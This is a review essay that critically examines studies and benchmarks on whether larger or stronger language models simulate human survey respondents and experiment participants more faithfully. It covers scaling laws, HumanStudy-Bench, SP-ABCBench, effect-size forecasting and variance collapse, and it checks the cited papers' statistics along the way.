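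The highest accuracy that scale could reach on this task depends on how predictable people's lives are from their earlier answers. Ziems and colleagues also estimate this limit, putting it at 77%, which is roughly where their straight line from loss to accuracy ends when the loss is zero. But a model with zero loss gives a probability of 1 to every answer people actually gave, so it must be right 100% of the time. The line would have to bend before the loss reaches zero, so 77% isn't a real ceiling.

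The relationship between this task and general ability is also uncertain. The paper reports that the general benchmark score accounts for 60% of the differences between models on the task, which implies a correlation of about 0.77, but the strongest correlation it reports with any single benchmark is 0.43. If no benchmark exceeds 0.43, a summary score that captures 62% of the variation in the benchmarks could reach a correlation of only about 0.55. The figures therefore probably come from different sets of models or contain an error.

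### Behavioural tasks that did not improve

Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't improve performance on at least a third of the behavioural tasks, based on eight of the 22 experiments they ranked. In one of the eight, loss didn't fall as compute grew. In the other seven, loss was a poor guide to accuracy (r² below 0.3), so they couldn't predict that accuracy would rise as loss fell.

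The experiment with the flat loss, by Eric Schulz and colleagues, is a multi-armed bandit task. Participants choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and have to balance trying new options against returning to ones that have given good results. Here the payoffs were correlated, so a good result from one option was also a clue about others. Ziems and colleagues suggest that people and models may use such clues differently. They note that the four tasks with the best scaling were also bandits, but describe the payoffs in those tasks as independent and stable.

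That description is wrong for at least one of the four. The 2018 experiment by Charley Wu and colleagues studied how people generalise between neighbouring options, which had similar payoffs, so correlated payoffs can't be the whole explanation. The flat result may also be specific to small models, because among the 35 larger ones, those with higher general ability had lower loss on Schulz's task (r² = 0.36).

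In five of the other seven experiments, loss fell significantly with compute, so "did not improve" is too harsh if the goal is simulation. As in the ultimatum-game example, a model can give more realistic probabilities without changing which choice it gives the highest probability. Its loss then falls while its accuracy stays the same.

The remaining two are stronger cases of failure. One is a set of risky choices, where loss showed no statistically significant trend with compute and had almost no relationship with accuracy (r² = 0.01). The other tests whether people's preference for immediate over later rewards explains how they explore. Ziems and colleagues note that a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, which would make risky choices hard for any model to predict.

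Suggested common features of the tasks that scaled poorly include unusual participants, large differences between individuals, and rules that change from one task to the next. These explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known. The type of experiment didn't predict how well it would scale, since bandit tasks appear at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

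One possible explanation was that small models hadn't understood the tasks from the prompt, and that larger ones would. To test this, Ziems and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 16 million tokens of Psych-101. They compared sizes on five tasks that had scaled poorly and two that had scaled well. The largest model was significantly better than the smallest on both tasks that had scaled well, and also on the poorly scaling task about choosing between immediate and later rewards. This last result suggests that the original models had lacked exposure to people like that task's participants.

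On the other four tasks, including the risky choices and Schulz's bandit, larger models had no significant advantage even after training. Ziems and colleagues take this as evidence that scale won't close the gap on these tasks, at least over this range of sizes. But larger models would also show no advantage if the smallest trained model were already close to the noise ceiling, because they would have little room to improve. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without an estimate of that ceiling for each task.

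### Populations that gain less

General ability was a good guide to fidelity for some countries and nearly useless for others. It accounted for 60% of the differences between the 35 models in how well they matched Canadians' answers to the World Values Survey, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Researchers can therefore use benchmark scores to choose a model for simulating Canadians, but the scores are little help for simulating Pakistanis.

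A model's general ability predicts its fidelity better for some countries than for others, which Ziems and colleagues attribute to the amount of training text about each country. They counted mentions of ten large cities per country in a sample of one billion tokens from DCLM, leaving out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, a city in both India and Pakistan. Canada's cities appeared 27,107 times, China's 15,235 and Myanmar's 761. Across countries, the logarithm of the count correlated at 0.7 with how well general ability predicted fidelity.

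The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper lists counts of city mentions for eight countries, and a correlation of 0.7 across so few points has a confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. Pakistan had the weakest link with general ability even though its cities appeared nearly five times as often as Myanmar's. The counts also come from DCLM, while the 35 models were trained on various other text collections.

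More compute may still improve fidelity, even though fidelity is only weakly linked to general ability. In the controlled suite, compute accounted for 90% of the variation in error for Myanmar. Those models all learned from the same mixture of text, so more compute generally meant training on more text about everything, including Myanmar. Commercial developers can change the mixture, and adding mathematics and code may raise benchmark scores without teaching the model anything about people in Myanmar.

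SimBench shows a similar weakness in simulating groups within a population. When Hu and colleagues asked leading models about a specific group instead of the general public, scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but by only 1.2 points for men or women. They chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on typical questions is probably smaller.

### Would 83 times more compute be enough?

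In Myanmar, the best of the 35 models had an average KL divergence of 0.48 from the survey answers, compared with 0.23 in India, the lowest of any country. A model would have a divergence of 0.48 if it predicted an 89% to 11% split between two options when people were evenly split. Ziems and colleagues estimate that the figure for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute, which is the most optimistic forecast in the paper.

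They get 83 from 10^(0.48/0.25), where −0.25 is the slope of the scaling law for Myanmar. This calculation assumes that the divergence falls by 0.25 every time compute grows tenfold. But the scaling law in the paper's own equation is a power law, and in a power law −0.25 is an exponent. The divergence after 83 times more compute would then be

0.48 × 83^−0.25 ≈ 0.16

This would be a real improvement, to a third of the starting value, but it isn't close to zero. If people split evenly between two answers, a model at this value would predict 76% and 24%. Reaching 0.05 would take about 8,500 times more compute, and a power law never reaches zero.

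The paper calls the improvements for Myanmar "log-linear", which could mean that the researchers fitted either a power law or a straight-line fall in the divergence itself. If they fitted a straight line, the arithmetic is right but the forecast is still unreliable. A KL divergence can't be negative, so a line that reaches zero at 83 times the compute and keeps falling must stop being accurate before that point.

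Sampling noise also limits how closely a model can match the survey data. The survey groups can have as few as 30 respondents. For a question with four options, a sample of 30 differs from the population it was drawn from by an average KL divergence of about 0.05, so even a perfect model would score about 0.05 on groups of this size.

Ziems and colleagues warn that their extrapolations are rough estimates of magnitude. In support, they cite a project by team member William Held, who extended a scaling law to 300 times the compute of his largest run and predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%. But predicting a model's overall loss is a different problem from predicting how well it matches survey respondents in one country. They also advise researchers who study well-represented populations to start investing in simulated surveys, and expect simulation to become cheaper,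 faster and more reliable than surveying people in places like Canada and China. The falling loss supports using simulations for pilot studies in such places, but not yet replacing the survey, because none of the 35 models had a loss below 0.23 for any country. That is like predicting an 80–20 split when people are evenly divided.

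## Why have some experiments found no advantage for larger models?

Two benchmarks from 2026 provide the main support for the view that more capable models don't imitate human participants more closely. Liu and colleagues concluded from HumanStudy-Bench that "raw capability metrics do not directly translate to behavioral simulation fidelity". *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that bigger and newer models often did worse on a benchmark called SP-ABCBench.

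HumanStudy-Bench and SP-ABCBench had models role-play participants, whereas the assistants in SimBench, whose scores rose with size, gave forecasts, which may explain part of the disagreement. The first two benchmarks are also weaker evidence about size than their conclusions suggest, because HumanStudy-Bench included no flagship model, most of the gap in SP-ABCBench comes from a single model, and neither has enough tasks to detect a modest advantage.

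### Twelve studies and ten models

HumanStudy-Bench contains twelve studies, four each on individual judgement, strategic games and social psychology. In one, people's estimates of unfamiliar quantities move towards a number they have just seen. In another, Princeton students believe that other students are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four specifications. The first gave the model no identity. The second described it as a human participant in a psychology experiment, the third added an age, gender and education, and the fourth added a life story written by another model. The task instructions were the same in all four.

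PAS, the estimated probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion, ranged from 0.289 for Grok 4.1 Fast with the role-play instruction to 0.531 for Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details. It averaged 0.397 over all 40 combinations.

The scores behind that 40% average had two peaks, because a simulation usually either reproduced an effect closely or missed it almost completely. Different models reproduced different effects, and no model was best on every test. The models differed most on tests of medium difficulty.

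With results this polarised, a few studies can decide the ranking. A model that reproduces one of the twelve studies perfectly instead of missing it completely gains a twelfth of a point (0.083), about a third of the gap between the best and worst of the 40 combinations.

Liu and colleagues report small standard errors, at most 0.014, for single models. They calculated them by resampling the participants within each of the twelve studies, so the errors don't measure how much a score would change with twelve other studies, which is what a researcher planning a new experiment needs to know.

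### The flagship models were cheap ones

Liu and colleagues compared "flagship" and open models using each model's best score over the four specifications. The flagship models averaged 0.450 and the open models 0.428, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The published scores give exactly these averages if the flagship group is the four proprietary models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. The appendix lists the identifier of every model tested, and these four are all from their developers' cheaper tiers. Haiku is below Sonnet and Opus in Anthropic's range, and Flash is below Pro in Google's. Nano is the smallest version of GPT-5, and Fast is a cheaper line of Grok. The comparison is therefore between inexpensive proprietary models and open-weight models, some of which are very large.

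An earlier version of the report also claimed that expensive flagship models did not outperform the others. Nine of its ten models were the same, and the tenth, Mistral Small Creative, was later replaced by Gemma 4 26B. So the claim was not carried over from a test that included flagship models.

The statistical test also had little chance of finding a difference, because it compared only four models with six. It was a Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a model from one group beats a model from the other. The proprietary models needed to win at least 22 of the 24 pairings to reach significance at the 5% level, and they won 15. The paper reports a p-value of 0.91, but the published scores give about 0.61, which is also far from significant.

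Sorting models by who owns them is a poor way to test whether capability matters. Gemini 3 Flash, probably the strongest of the ten on general benchmarks, had the highest PAS. One model can't establish a trend, but this result hardly suggests that capability is irrelevant.

### What happened as size increased

The six open-weight models allow a better test because their sizes are public, but size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number used for each token. These numbers differ for five of the six, which are mixture-of-experts models that divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each token. The sixth, Mistral Nemo, uses all of its parameters for every token.

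| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | PAS, average of four specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 12 | 0.465 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 3.6 | 0.418 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 4 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 80 | 3 | 0.405 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 5.1 | 0.380 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 0.364 |

Mistral Nemo, a 2024 model, had the highest average of all ten models, including the proprietary ones. It ranked first with no specification and with the role-play instruction, second with demographic details, and third with a life story.

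The open-weight models with more total parameters tended to do worse. The rank correlation between total parameters and average PAS is −0.83, which narrowly misses statistical significance with only six models (p ≈ 0.06). If size is measured by parameters used per token, the correlation is only −0.31, and Mistral Nemo moves from the smallest model to the second-largest. The six models also come from five developers and differ in age, training text and post-training, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that size was the cause.

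OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are a more closely matched pair. With no specification, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 0.464 and the 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.347. This gap is about six times its standard error, so a different sample of simulated participants would be very unlikely to reverse it. With the role-play instruction, the larger model was slightly ahead, at 0.393 against 0.379. The smaller model was ahead with demographic details (0.416 against 0.389) and with a life story (0.411 against 0.393). The gaps in these last three conditions are all within about one and a half standard errors.

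The smaller GPT-OSS model was clearly better in one condition and about equal in the other three. The gap of 0.117 in that condition is equivalent to changing the result of only one and a half studies out of twelve. The larger model has more than five times as many parameters in total, but it uses only about 1.4 times as many per token. The pair is a counterexample to the rule that the larger model in a family is always the better participant, but it doesn't show what a large increase in computation per token would do.

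### Does the specification matter more than the model?

In the earlier version, Liu and colleagues concluded that the design of the simulated participant matters more than the number of parameters. Adding demographic details raised the average PAS from 0.382 with no specification to 0.415, and every model except GPT-OSS 20B improved, nine of the ten tested. Adding a life story as well made almost no difference on average, but it raised the PAS of some models, such as Qwen3 Next (by 0.056), and lowered that of others, such as Grok 4.1 Fast (by 0.055).

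However, the choice of model made a larger difference to the total score. The best and worst models were 0.12 to 0.17 apart when given the same specification, while the best and worst specifications for a given model were 0.03 to 0.13 apart, and 0.07 on average. Liu and colleagues report that specifications can differ by more than 0.32 within a single study, but many of these gains and losses cancel out over twelve studies.

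The best model changes with the specification. Mistral Nemo performed best when the model had no personal details, and Gemini 3 Flash did when it had them. The results therefore support testing models and specifications together, rather than choosing a model carelessly and relying on a good specification.

Mixing models didn't help either. Liu and colleagues drew one of the ten models at random for each trial, hoping that a varied set of models would behave more like a varied population. This scored 0.327 on average, compared with 0.397 for single models. They suggest that the models' conflicting tendencies diluted the effects.

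### Had the models memorised the studies?

All twelve studies are famous, so larger models could score better by remembering them, as they could in SimBench. Liu and colleagues checked in two ways whether memory affects the scores.

For the first, they rewrote the materials of two studies. One is Joshua Knobe's experiment on side effects, in which a company chairman starts a programme for profit, knowing but not caring that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he helped intentionally. The other is the trust game, in which one player can send another some of $10, the amount sent triples, and the receiver decides how much to return.

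| Study | Original wording | Reworded | Names and places removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

These are average PAS values for four models with three runs each. The scores fell only slightly, so the models weren't relying on the exact wording. They could still have recognised the original experiment, because the new versions kept the same structure, quantities and answer options.

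In the second check, models therefore had to name the source after seeing the materials. DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's study in every run and GPT-OSS 120B in only 5%, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly (0.998 and 0.997). For the trust game, DeepSeek identified the source in 95% of runs and GPT-OSS in 65%, but they scored only 0.293 and 0.353.

This is good evidence that recognising a study isn't enough to reproduce it. It is weaker evidence that recognition has no effect on the score, because it covers only two models and two studies, and memory could hardly raise a score of 0.997.

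Liu and colleagues argue that any remaining benefit from memory would have raised the scores, so the true gap between models and people would be wider. But memory might also lower a score. In game theory's standard solution to the trust game, a selfish receiver keeps everything, so the first player sends nothing. A model that recognised the game and played this solution would behave less like a person. Neither check compared models of different sizes within a family, so they can't show whether memory raises or lowers larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores.

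### Thirty tests of privacy and security

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether simulated users could help companies find privacy and security problems before releasing a product. They derived 30 tests from 15 earlier studies of people. Four tests compare the models' answers to attitude questionnaires with the published answers, and 11 recreate experiments on behaviour, such as one on whether people disclose more on a casual-looking website than a professional-looking one. The other 15 check relationships, such as whether participants who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing information. Each test gets a score from 0 to 100, and a model's overall score is the average.

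For the main comparison, every simulated participant had a sex, age, education and income drawn from American census data to match the original sample as closely as possible. The comparison covered eleven models but had twelve entries, because GPT-5 was tested at two levels of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored highest, at 63.63, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 50.36.

Several small models beat larger models from the same family. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 60.96, more than ten points above GPT-4.1, and Flash-Lite scored five points above the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the OpenAI models, the two smallest (GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Nano) averaged 60.30, while GPT-4.1 and the two settings of GPT-5 averaged 56.48. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of parameters in these models, so "smaller" and "larger" are based on their names and prices.

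The four-point gap is almost entirely due to GPT-4.1's low score. Without that model, the larger group averages 59.55, less than a point below the smaller one. The same score also explains why newer OpenAI models looked better than older ones. The GPT-5 entries averaged 59.89, while the GPT-4.1 family averaged 57.04, or 60.38 without GPT-4.1 itself. Nine of the twelve entries, from second to tenth place, are within 2.5 points of one another.

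GPT-4.1's poor result also depended on the specification. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with three richer specifications: a general life story, a life story that included attitudes to privacy and security, and one written for the particular test. With the test-specific one, GPT-4.1 gained 7.4 points and GPT-4.1 Mini lost 6.6, so GPT-4.1 went from ten points behind Mini to more than three points ahead.

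The table shows how models from the same family ranked among the twelve entries, where 1 is best. Each cell lists the smaller model first. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano were all run with minimal reasoning.

| Models compared | Demographics only | General life story | Privacy life story | Test-specific life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 | 6, 12 | 1, 12 | 2, 6 | 5, 10 |
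| GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 | 2, 12 | 6, 12 | 4, 6 | 12, 10 |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 | 3, 5 | 11, 7 | 8, 9 | 3, 6 |
| GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 | 7, 5 | 4, 7 | 7, 9 | 1, 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Flash | 1, 10 | 9, 3 | 5, 3 | 2, 7 |

The smaller model ranked higher in 15 of these 20 comparisons, or 8 of 12 excluding GPT-4.1. These results lean towards the smaller models, but the comparisons reuse the same models and tests, and many of the score differences are tiny. Only GPT-4.1 Nano ranked above its larger counterpart with every specification.

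### No test of significance

Li and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on these scores. They had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a low 0.3 when the simulated participants answered. They reasoned that repeated runs would give nearly identical results, so they could make any difference significant just by running more simulations. (The setting wasn't available for the GPT-5 models, which used the default.)

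The argument is correct for variation between runs, but scores also varied between tests, from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 27 points. An average over 30 tests therefore has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing two models on the same tests removes some of this uncertainty, because a test that is hard for one may be hard for the other. But unless their scores are very strongly correlated across tests, a difference of four points could easily disappear with another 30 tests.

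The 30 tests also provide fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence. Five relate the same security questionnaire to five other scales, and eight more involve a second short questionnaire, so a model that answers either questionnaire strangely can lose points on several tests at once.

### A behaviour score that favours exaggeration

Another problem affects the eleven behaviour tests. For each one, Li and colleagues divide the rate of some behaviour in one condition by its rate in the other, with the conditions ordered so that the human effect should give a ratio r above 1. The score is

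s = 50r if r is between 0 and 1

s = 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100 if r is above 1, with r capped at 100

A simulation that finds no effect (r = 1) scores 50, and one that finds a modest effect in the wrong direction (r = 0.8) scores 40. If 70% of simulated participants disclose something on the casual website and 50% on the professional one, r is 1.4 and the score is about 54. If the rates are 70% and 7%, r is 10 and the score is 75.

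The formula doesn't include the human ratio, although the appendix describes closeness to the published ratio as a sign of better alignment for several of these tests. If people's real ratio was 1.4, a simulation that matched it exactly would score 54, and one that made the effect far too large would score 75.

A score above 95, which the paper presents as high alignment, requires a ratio of more than 63. The ratio can get that high when almost nobody shows the behaviour in one of the conditions. In a test about signing up to a website, one set of 100 simulated participants all gave false information when the page had no link to a privacy policy, and only 21 did so when it had one. The share giving real information therefore rose from 0% to 79%, which makes the ratio infinite. Under the cap, this result would score 100 whatever people had done in the original study.

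The behaviour scores measure whether an effect goes in the right direction and how extreme it is. The median score was 51.51, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.15. That ratio could reflect a faithful copy of a small human effect or a failure to reproduce a large one. A difference in score between a small and a large model is just as ambiguous, because the lower-scoring model may be the more realistic one.

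One of the eleven tests may have its ratio inverted. In the original experiment, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over what would be published. The appendix divides disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control and states that a ratio above 1 matches the human result, but such a ratio would mean the opposite. The mistake may be only in the description, but if the software scores the test this way, it gives more points to simulations that show the reverse of the human effect.

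Li and colleagues changed how strictly they scored the attitude and relationship tests by a quarter or more, and their rankings changed little. They did not vary the behaviour formula in this check. A better formula would compare the logarithm of the simulated ratio with that of the human ratio, so that an effect five times too large would lose as many points as one five times too small.

The other nineteen tests compare simulated results with published values, so they don't share the behaviour score's problems. GPT-4.1 Nano had the highest average of any model on the attitude tests, 78.56, and Flash-Lite had the highest on the relationship tests, 70.32. Small models can therefore do well when scored against human results.

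### How large an advantage could have gone unnoticed?

Neither benchmark showed a reliable advantage for larger models, but this doesn't prove that there is none. To show that size makes no practical difference, researchers would have to choose the smallest advantage worth paying for and then rule it out. Suppose a researcher would pay for the larger model if it scored five points more on SP-ABCBench. The standard error of each model's average is about five points, so near-equal scores for two models can't exclude a true five-point difference in either direction.

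The benchmarks rule out a large advantage that appears in every model family and with every specification. GPT-OSS 120B was never clearly ahead of the 20-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4.1 never ranked above its Nano version. A researcher who picked the larger model without testing it would have paid more in both cases and, at least with some specifications, got a model that reproduced human behaviour less well.

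## Do stronger models capture averages, spread and individuals equally well?

Stronger models don't capture all three equally well. Newer models are far better than older ones at forecasting the average result of an experiment, and they sometimes reproduce more effects when they simulate the participants. But their simulated participants still give answers that are too similar. In one recent comparison, three frontier models exaggerated effects more than a small open-weight model did, and were only slightly better at predicting individuals.

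### Forecasting average effects

The largest test of forecasting, by Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. GPT-4 made its predictions by simulating respondents, but the method is closer to forecasting than to role-play because it keeps only the average answer in each condition.

The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real results across 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memory of published results can't be the main explanation for the accuracy. The final version also found high correlations for prominent open-weight models.

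GPT-4's estimates were around twice the size of the real effects, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. The correlation doesn't reflect this error. Halving every prediction would fix it only if the estimates are too large by about the same factor in every experiment, and a researcher can't know that without human results from similar experiments.

The forecasts had lower correlations across the 606 effects in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many treatments at once. These correlations were still comparable to those of pooled experts. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests that people and GPT-4 make partly different mistakes.

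In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effect sizes was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts.

This is a large gain, but it comes from one experiment and two models that differ in more than size. A successor to GPT-4 could raise the correlation by at most 0.11, and by less if the human results are noisy, so any further improvement would have to be mainly in the size of the predicted effects.

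Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) went beyond surveys and built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which test treatments in everyday settings. It was 78% accurate. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes what appears to be the same project, but gives the number of experiments as 319 and reports lower accuracy for studies about gender and for those outside Western countries. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a new population.

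### Effects that appear when models play participants

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* replayed nine experiments on business decisions. The human benchmark is unusually reliable because several research teams had recently repeated all nine experiments in different places and got consistent results.

In one of them, participants decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. People tend to order less than the most profitable quantity when the profit margin is high and more when it is low. Other experiments involve several players, such as a manufacturer who privately knows the likely demand and a supplier who must decide whether to believe the manufacturer's forecast. The models received the same instructions as people, and simulated participants who played several rounds kept a record of earlier ones. Each simulation produced as many observations as the human study.

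The models included Llama in three sizes, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen in four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion. They largely reproduced the effects, but nine experiments are too few to compare sizes reliably. If a large model reproduced seven effects and a small one only three of those seven, a difference this lopsided would still arise by chance about one time in eight between equally good models.

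Reproducing an effect is also a lenient test. Suppose the most profitable orders are 75 units of one product and 25 of another. A model that orders exactly 60 and 40 in every run shows the human bias in both cases, but real participants' orders would range from a handful of units to the maximum. The study found gaps of this kind in most settings, including for strong proprietary models. The simulated answers often lacked extreme choices and distinct clusters of people following different strategies.

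When Hoq and Weninger replayed their experiment with language models, the strongest model came closest to the size of the human effects. They had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half also saw an AI-generated label rating each headline's accuracy. They turned every human observation into a prompt with the person's political affiliation, any other available demographic details, the headline and any label. They gave these prompts to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose size is not public.

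| Participants | Gap between own side's and other side's headlines | Effect of labels (partial η²) | The same effect as an approximate Cohen's d | Correlation with human changes in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.11 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 0.168 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the labels account for, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. The fourth column converts it to d using the formula 2√(η²/(1 − η²)), which is roughly right for two groups of similar size. The labels had a tiny effect on people and a large one on Llama, whose d was about eight times the human value. GPT-5.2 was close to the human value. It was also the only model that came near the human gap between headlines that favoured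 the participant's own side and those that favoured the other side.

The last column compares changes in rating for 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. Gemma did practically as well as GPT-5.2 here, although the changes it predicted were too small. So the 9-billion-parameter model could already predict which headlines people would reconsider, and the stronger model's advantage was mostly in predicting how much they would change their ratings.

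This is a good result for the strongest model, but a narrow one, because the three models come from different developers and generations and the study covers a single experiment. Hoq and Weninger also set the temperature to zero, so two simulated participants with the same description gave the same rating to the same headline under the same condition. That removes a source of variation that any human sample has, so the study can't show how well any of the models would reproduce ordinary disagreement between similar people. The setting can also inflate η² by itself, though it doesn't explain why Llama was so far off when the other two weren't.

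*LLMs in the Lab* similarly found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all reproduced the direction of the human effects in a mathematical reasoning task and a social judgement task, but differed in how closely they matched the size. Gemini consistently overestimated the effects, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. Direction is therefore a poor way to rank capable models, because they may all get it right.

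### Why spread is harder than the average

A sample of simulated people can have the right overall spread even when the differences between its groups are wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give nearly the same answer to some questions.

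Suppose 70% of one group supports a policy and 30% opposes it, while a second group of the same size splits the other way. In a simulation, everyone in the first group supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it. The real and simulated populations both split 50–50 overall, so a researcher who checked only the totals would not notice that the simulation removes all disagreement within each group and widens the gap in support between them from 40 percentage points to 100.

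Hoq and Weninger found a milder version of this. In the human data, the effect of the labels differed slightly between liberals, moderates and conservatives (partial η² = 0.002). The difference was larger in Gemma's responses (0.008) and Llama's (0.011). GPT-5.2, the strongest model, showed almost no difference, so it avoided the exaggeration but also missed the small difference in the human data.

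Some of the missing spread comes from how researchers draw answers from a model, which has little to do with the model's ability. If a model gives an answer the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the probability becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves a model's answer probabilities unchanged. A model that splits 90–10 between two answers at T = 1 will split 75–25 at T = 2 and about 99–1 at T = 0.5. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* varied the temperature and the rules for discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. Suitable settings brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution, and some open-weight models then matched or beat larger proprietary models running on default settings. Asking the models to reason step by step was less reliable, helping in some experiments and hurting in others.

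If adjusting the temperature, which is free, can close the gap between a small model and a large one, then at least part of that gap wasn't due to a difference in what the models had learned about people. But the comparison slightly favours the small model if the larger ones keep their default settings. Temperature also can't change which answer a model ranks highest. If most people choose B and the model gives A the higher probability, no temperature will make it choose B more often than A. Finding the best temperature also requires human answers to compare with, which a researcher running a new experiment doesn't have.

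### Three frontier models against a small one

Ye and colleagues report the comparison least favourable to stronger models. They designed their own model, Chiron, partly to fix the lack of spread. To build it, they further trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results.

Published articles on experiments usually report averages and standard deviations but not each person's answers, so Ye and colleagues constructed respondents to fit the published figures for 63 studies. They selected answers generated by various language models and edited them until each group had the right average, spread and effect size. Chiron then trained on the same prompt many times, with a different respondent's answers each time, so it could reduce its training error only by spreading its probabilities to match the spread of the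 constructed answers.

Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 15 other studies with 45 experimental conditions. They compared it with the original Qwen model and with three models they call frontier models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Every model played participants, 4,277 in all, and the researchers applied each study's original scoring to the answers.

The Qwen model's average error in Cohen's d was 0.798, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for the three frontier models and 0.224 for Chiron. The general-purpose models differed little in how often they got the direction of an effect right, with 33 to 35 correct out of 42, compared with 38 for Chiron.

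The frontier models' average error of 3.895 in effect size (d) is too large to come only from overestimating how much people would change their minds. On a seven-point scale where human answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, a shift of 3.895 standard deviations would be 4.9 points, which is most of the scale. The more likely cause is variance collapse, where a model's answers barely differ from one another. This inflates d because d is the difference between means divided by the standard deviation. In one comparison, the answers from each of the three frontier models did not vary at all.

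This also means that one or two experiments could account for a large part of the difference in average error between the frontier models, or between them and Qwen. The average covers 25 effects, so a single effect with a simulated d of 50 would add about 2 to it. Ye and colleagues also report the error in the distributions of answers, which is less sensitive to a tiny spread. It was about 0.125 for Qwen and at most 0.164 for the frontier models, compared with 0.076 for Chiron. The frontier models' error was therefore at most a third higher than Qwen's on this measure, whereas their average error on the effects was up to five times Qwen's.

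Narrow answers also explain why the frontier models beat Chiron on agreement about statistical significance. When answers vary little, even small differences come out significant, and most of the published results were significant. The four general-purpose models therefore produced 19 to 22 more significant differences than Chiron did, and the ones that were real effects counted in their favour.

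The data don't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models distort effects more, or their claim that post-training is the cause. The four general-purpose models come from four developers and differ in architecture, training text, size and post-training. The presumably weakest model has the lowest error, but one small model and three larger ones can't show a trend with size. Showing a trend would require several sizes from the same family.

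The paper calls the Qwen model a "base model", which may only mean that Chiron was built on it. Since the Qwen3 generation, Alibaba has usually put "Base" in the names of its Qwen models that have had only pre-training, and left it out of the names of post-trained ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has no such suffix, so it had probably been post-trained, like the frontier models. If so, the comparison is between assistants from different developers, and it can't show what post-training did to any of them.

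### Predicting particular people

To simulate specific individuals, researchers often build digital twins from those people's earlier answers or writing. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study which found that such twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. Ye and colleagues' data partly answer the separate question of whether stronger models make better twins.

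Each model received part of a person's record, such as some questionnaire answers or social media posts, and had to predict the withheld items. The test had 4,767 cases in 29 areas, including personality, values and vocational interests. Qwen predicted 38.2% of the withheld items correctly. The frontier models did worse than Qwen on effect sizes but better on individuals, predicting between 39.3% and 41.8% of the items correctly.

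The reversal makes sense because accuracy measures only whether each answer is right and doesn't penalise a model for giving similar people the same answer. Frontier models may be slightly better at predicting how people differ but still produce too little variation when they simulate a group.

Chiron reached 50.4%, which shows that the records contained information the other models did not use. But most of its lead was in areas where it had trained on other people's answers. It scored 52.2% there, nearly ten points above the best general-purpose model. In the four areas left out of its prediction training, it scored 39.1%, compared with 37.0% for the best of the other models.

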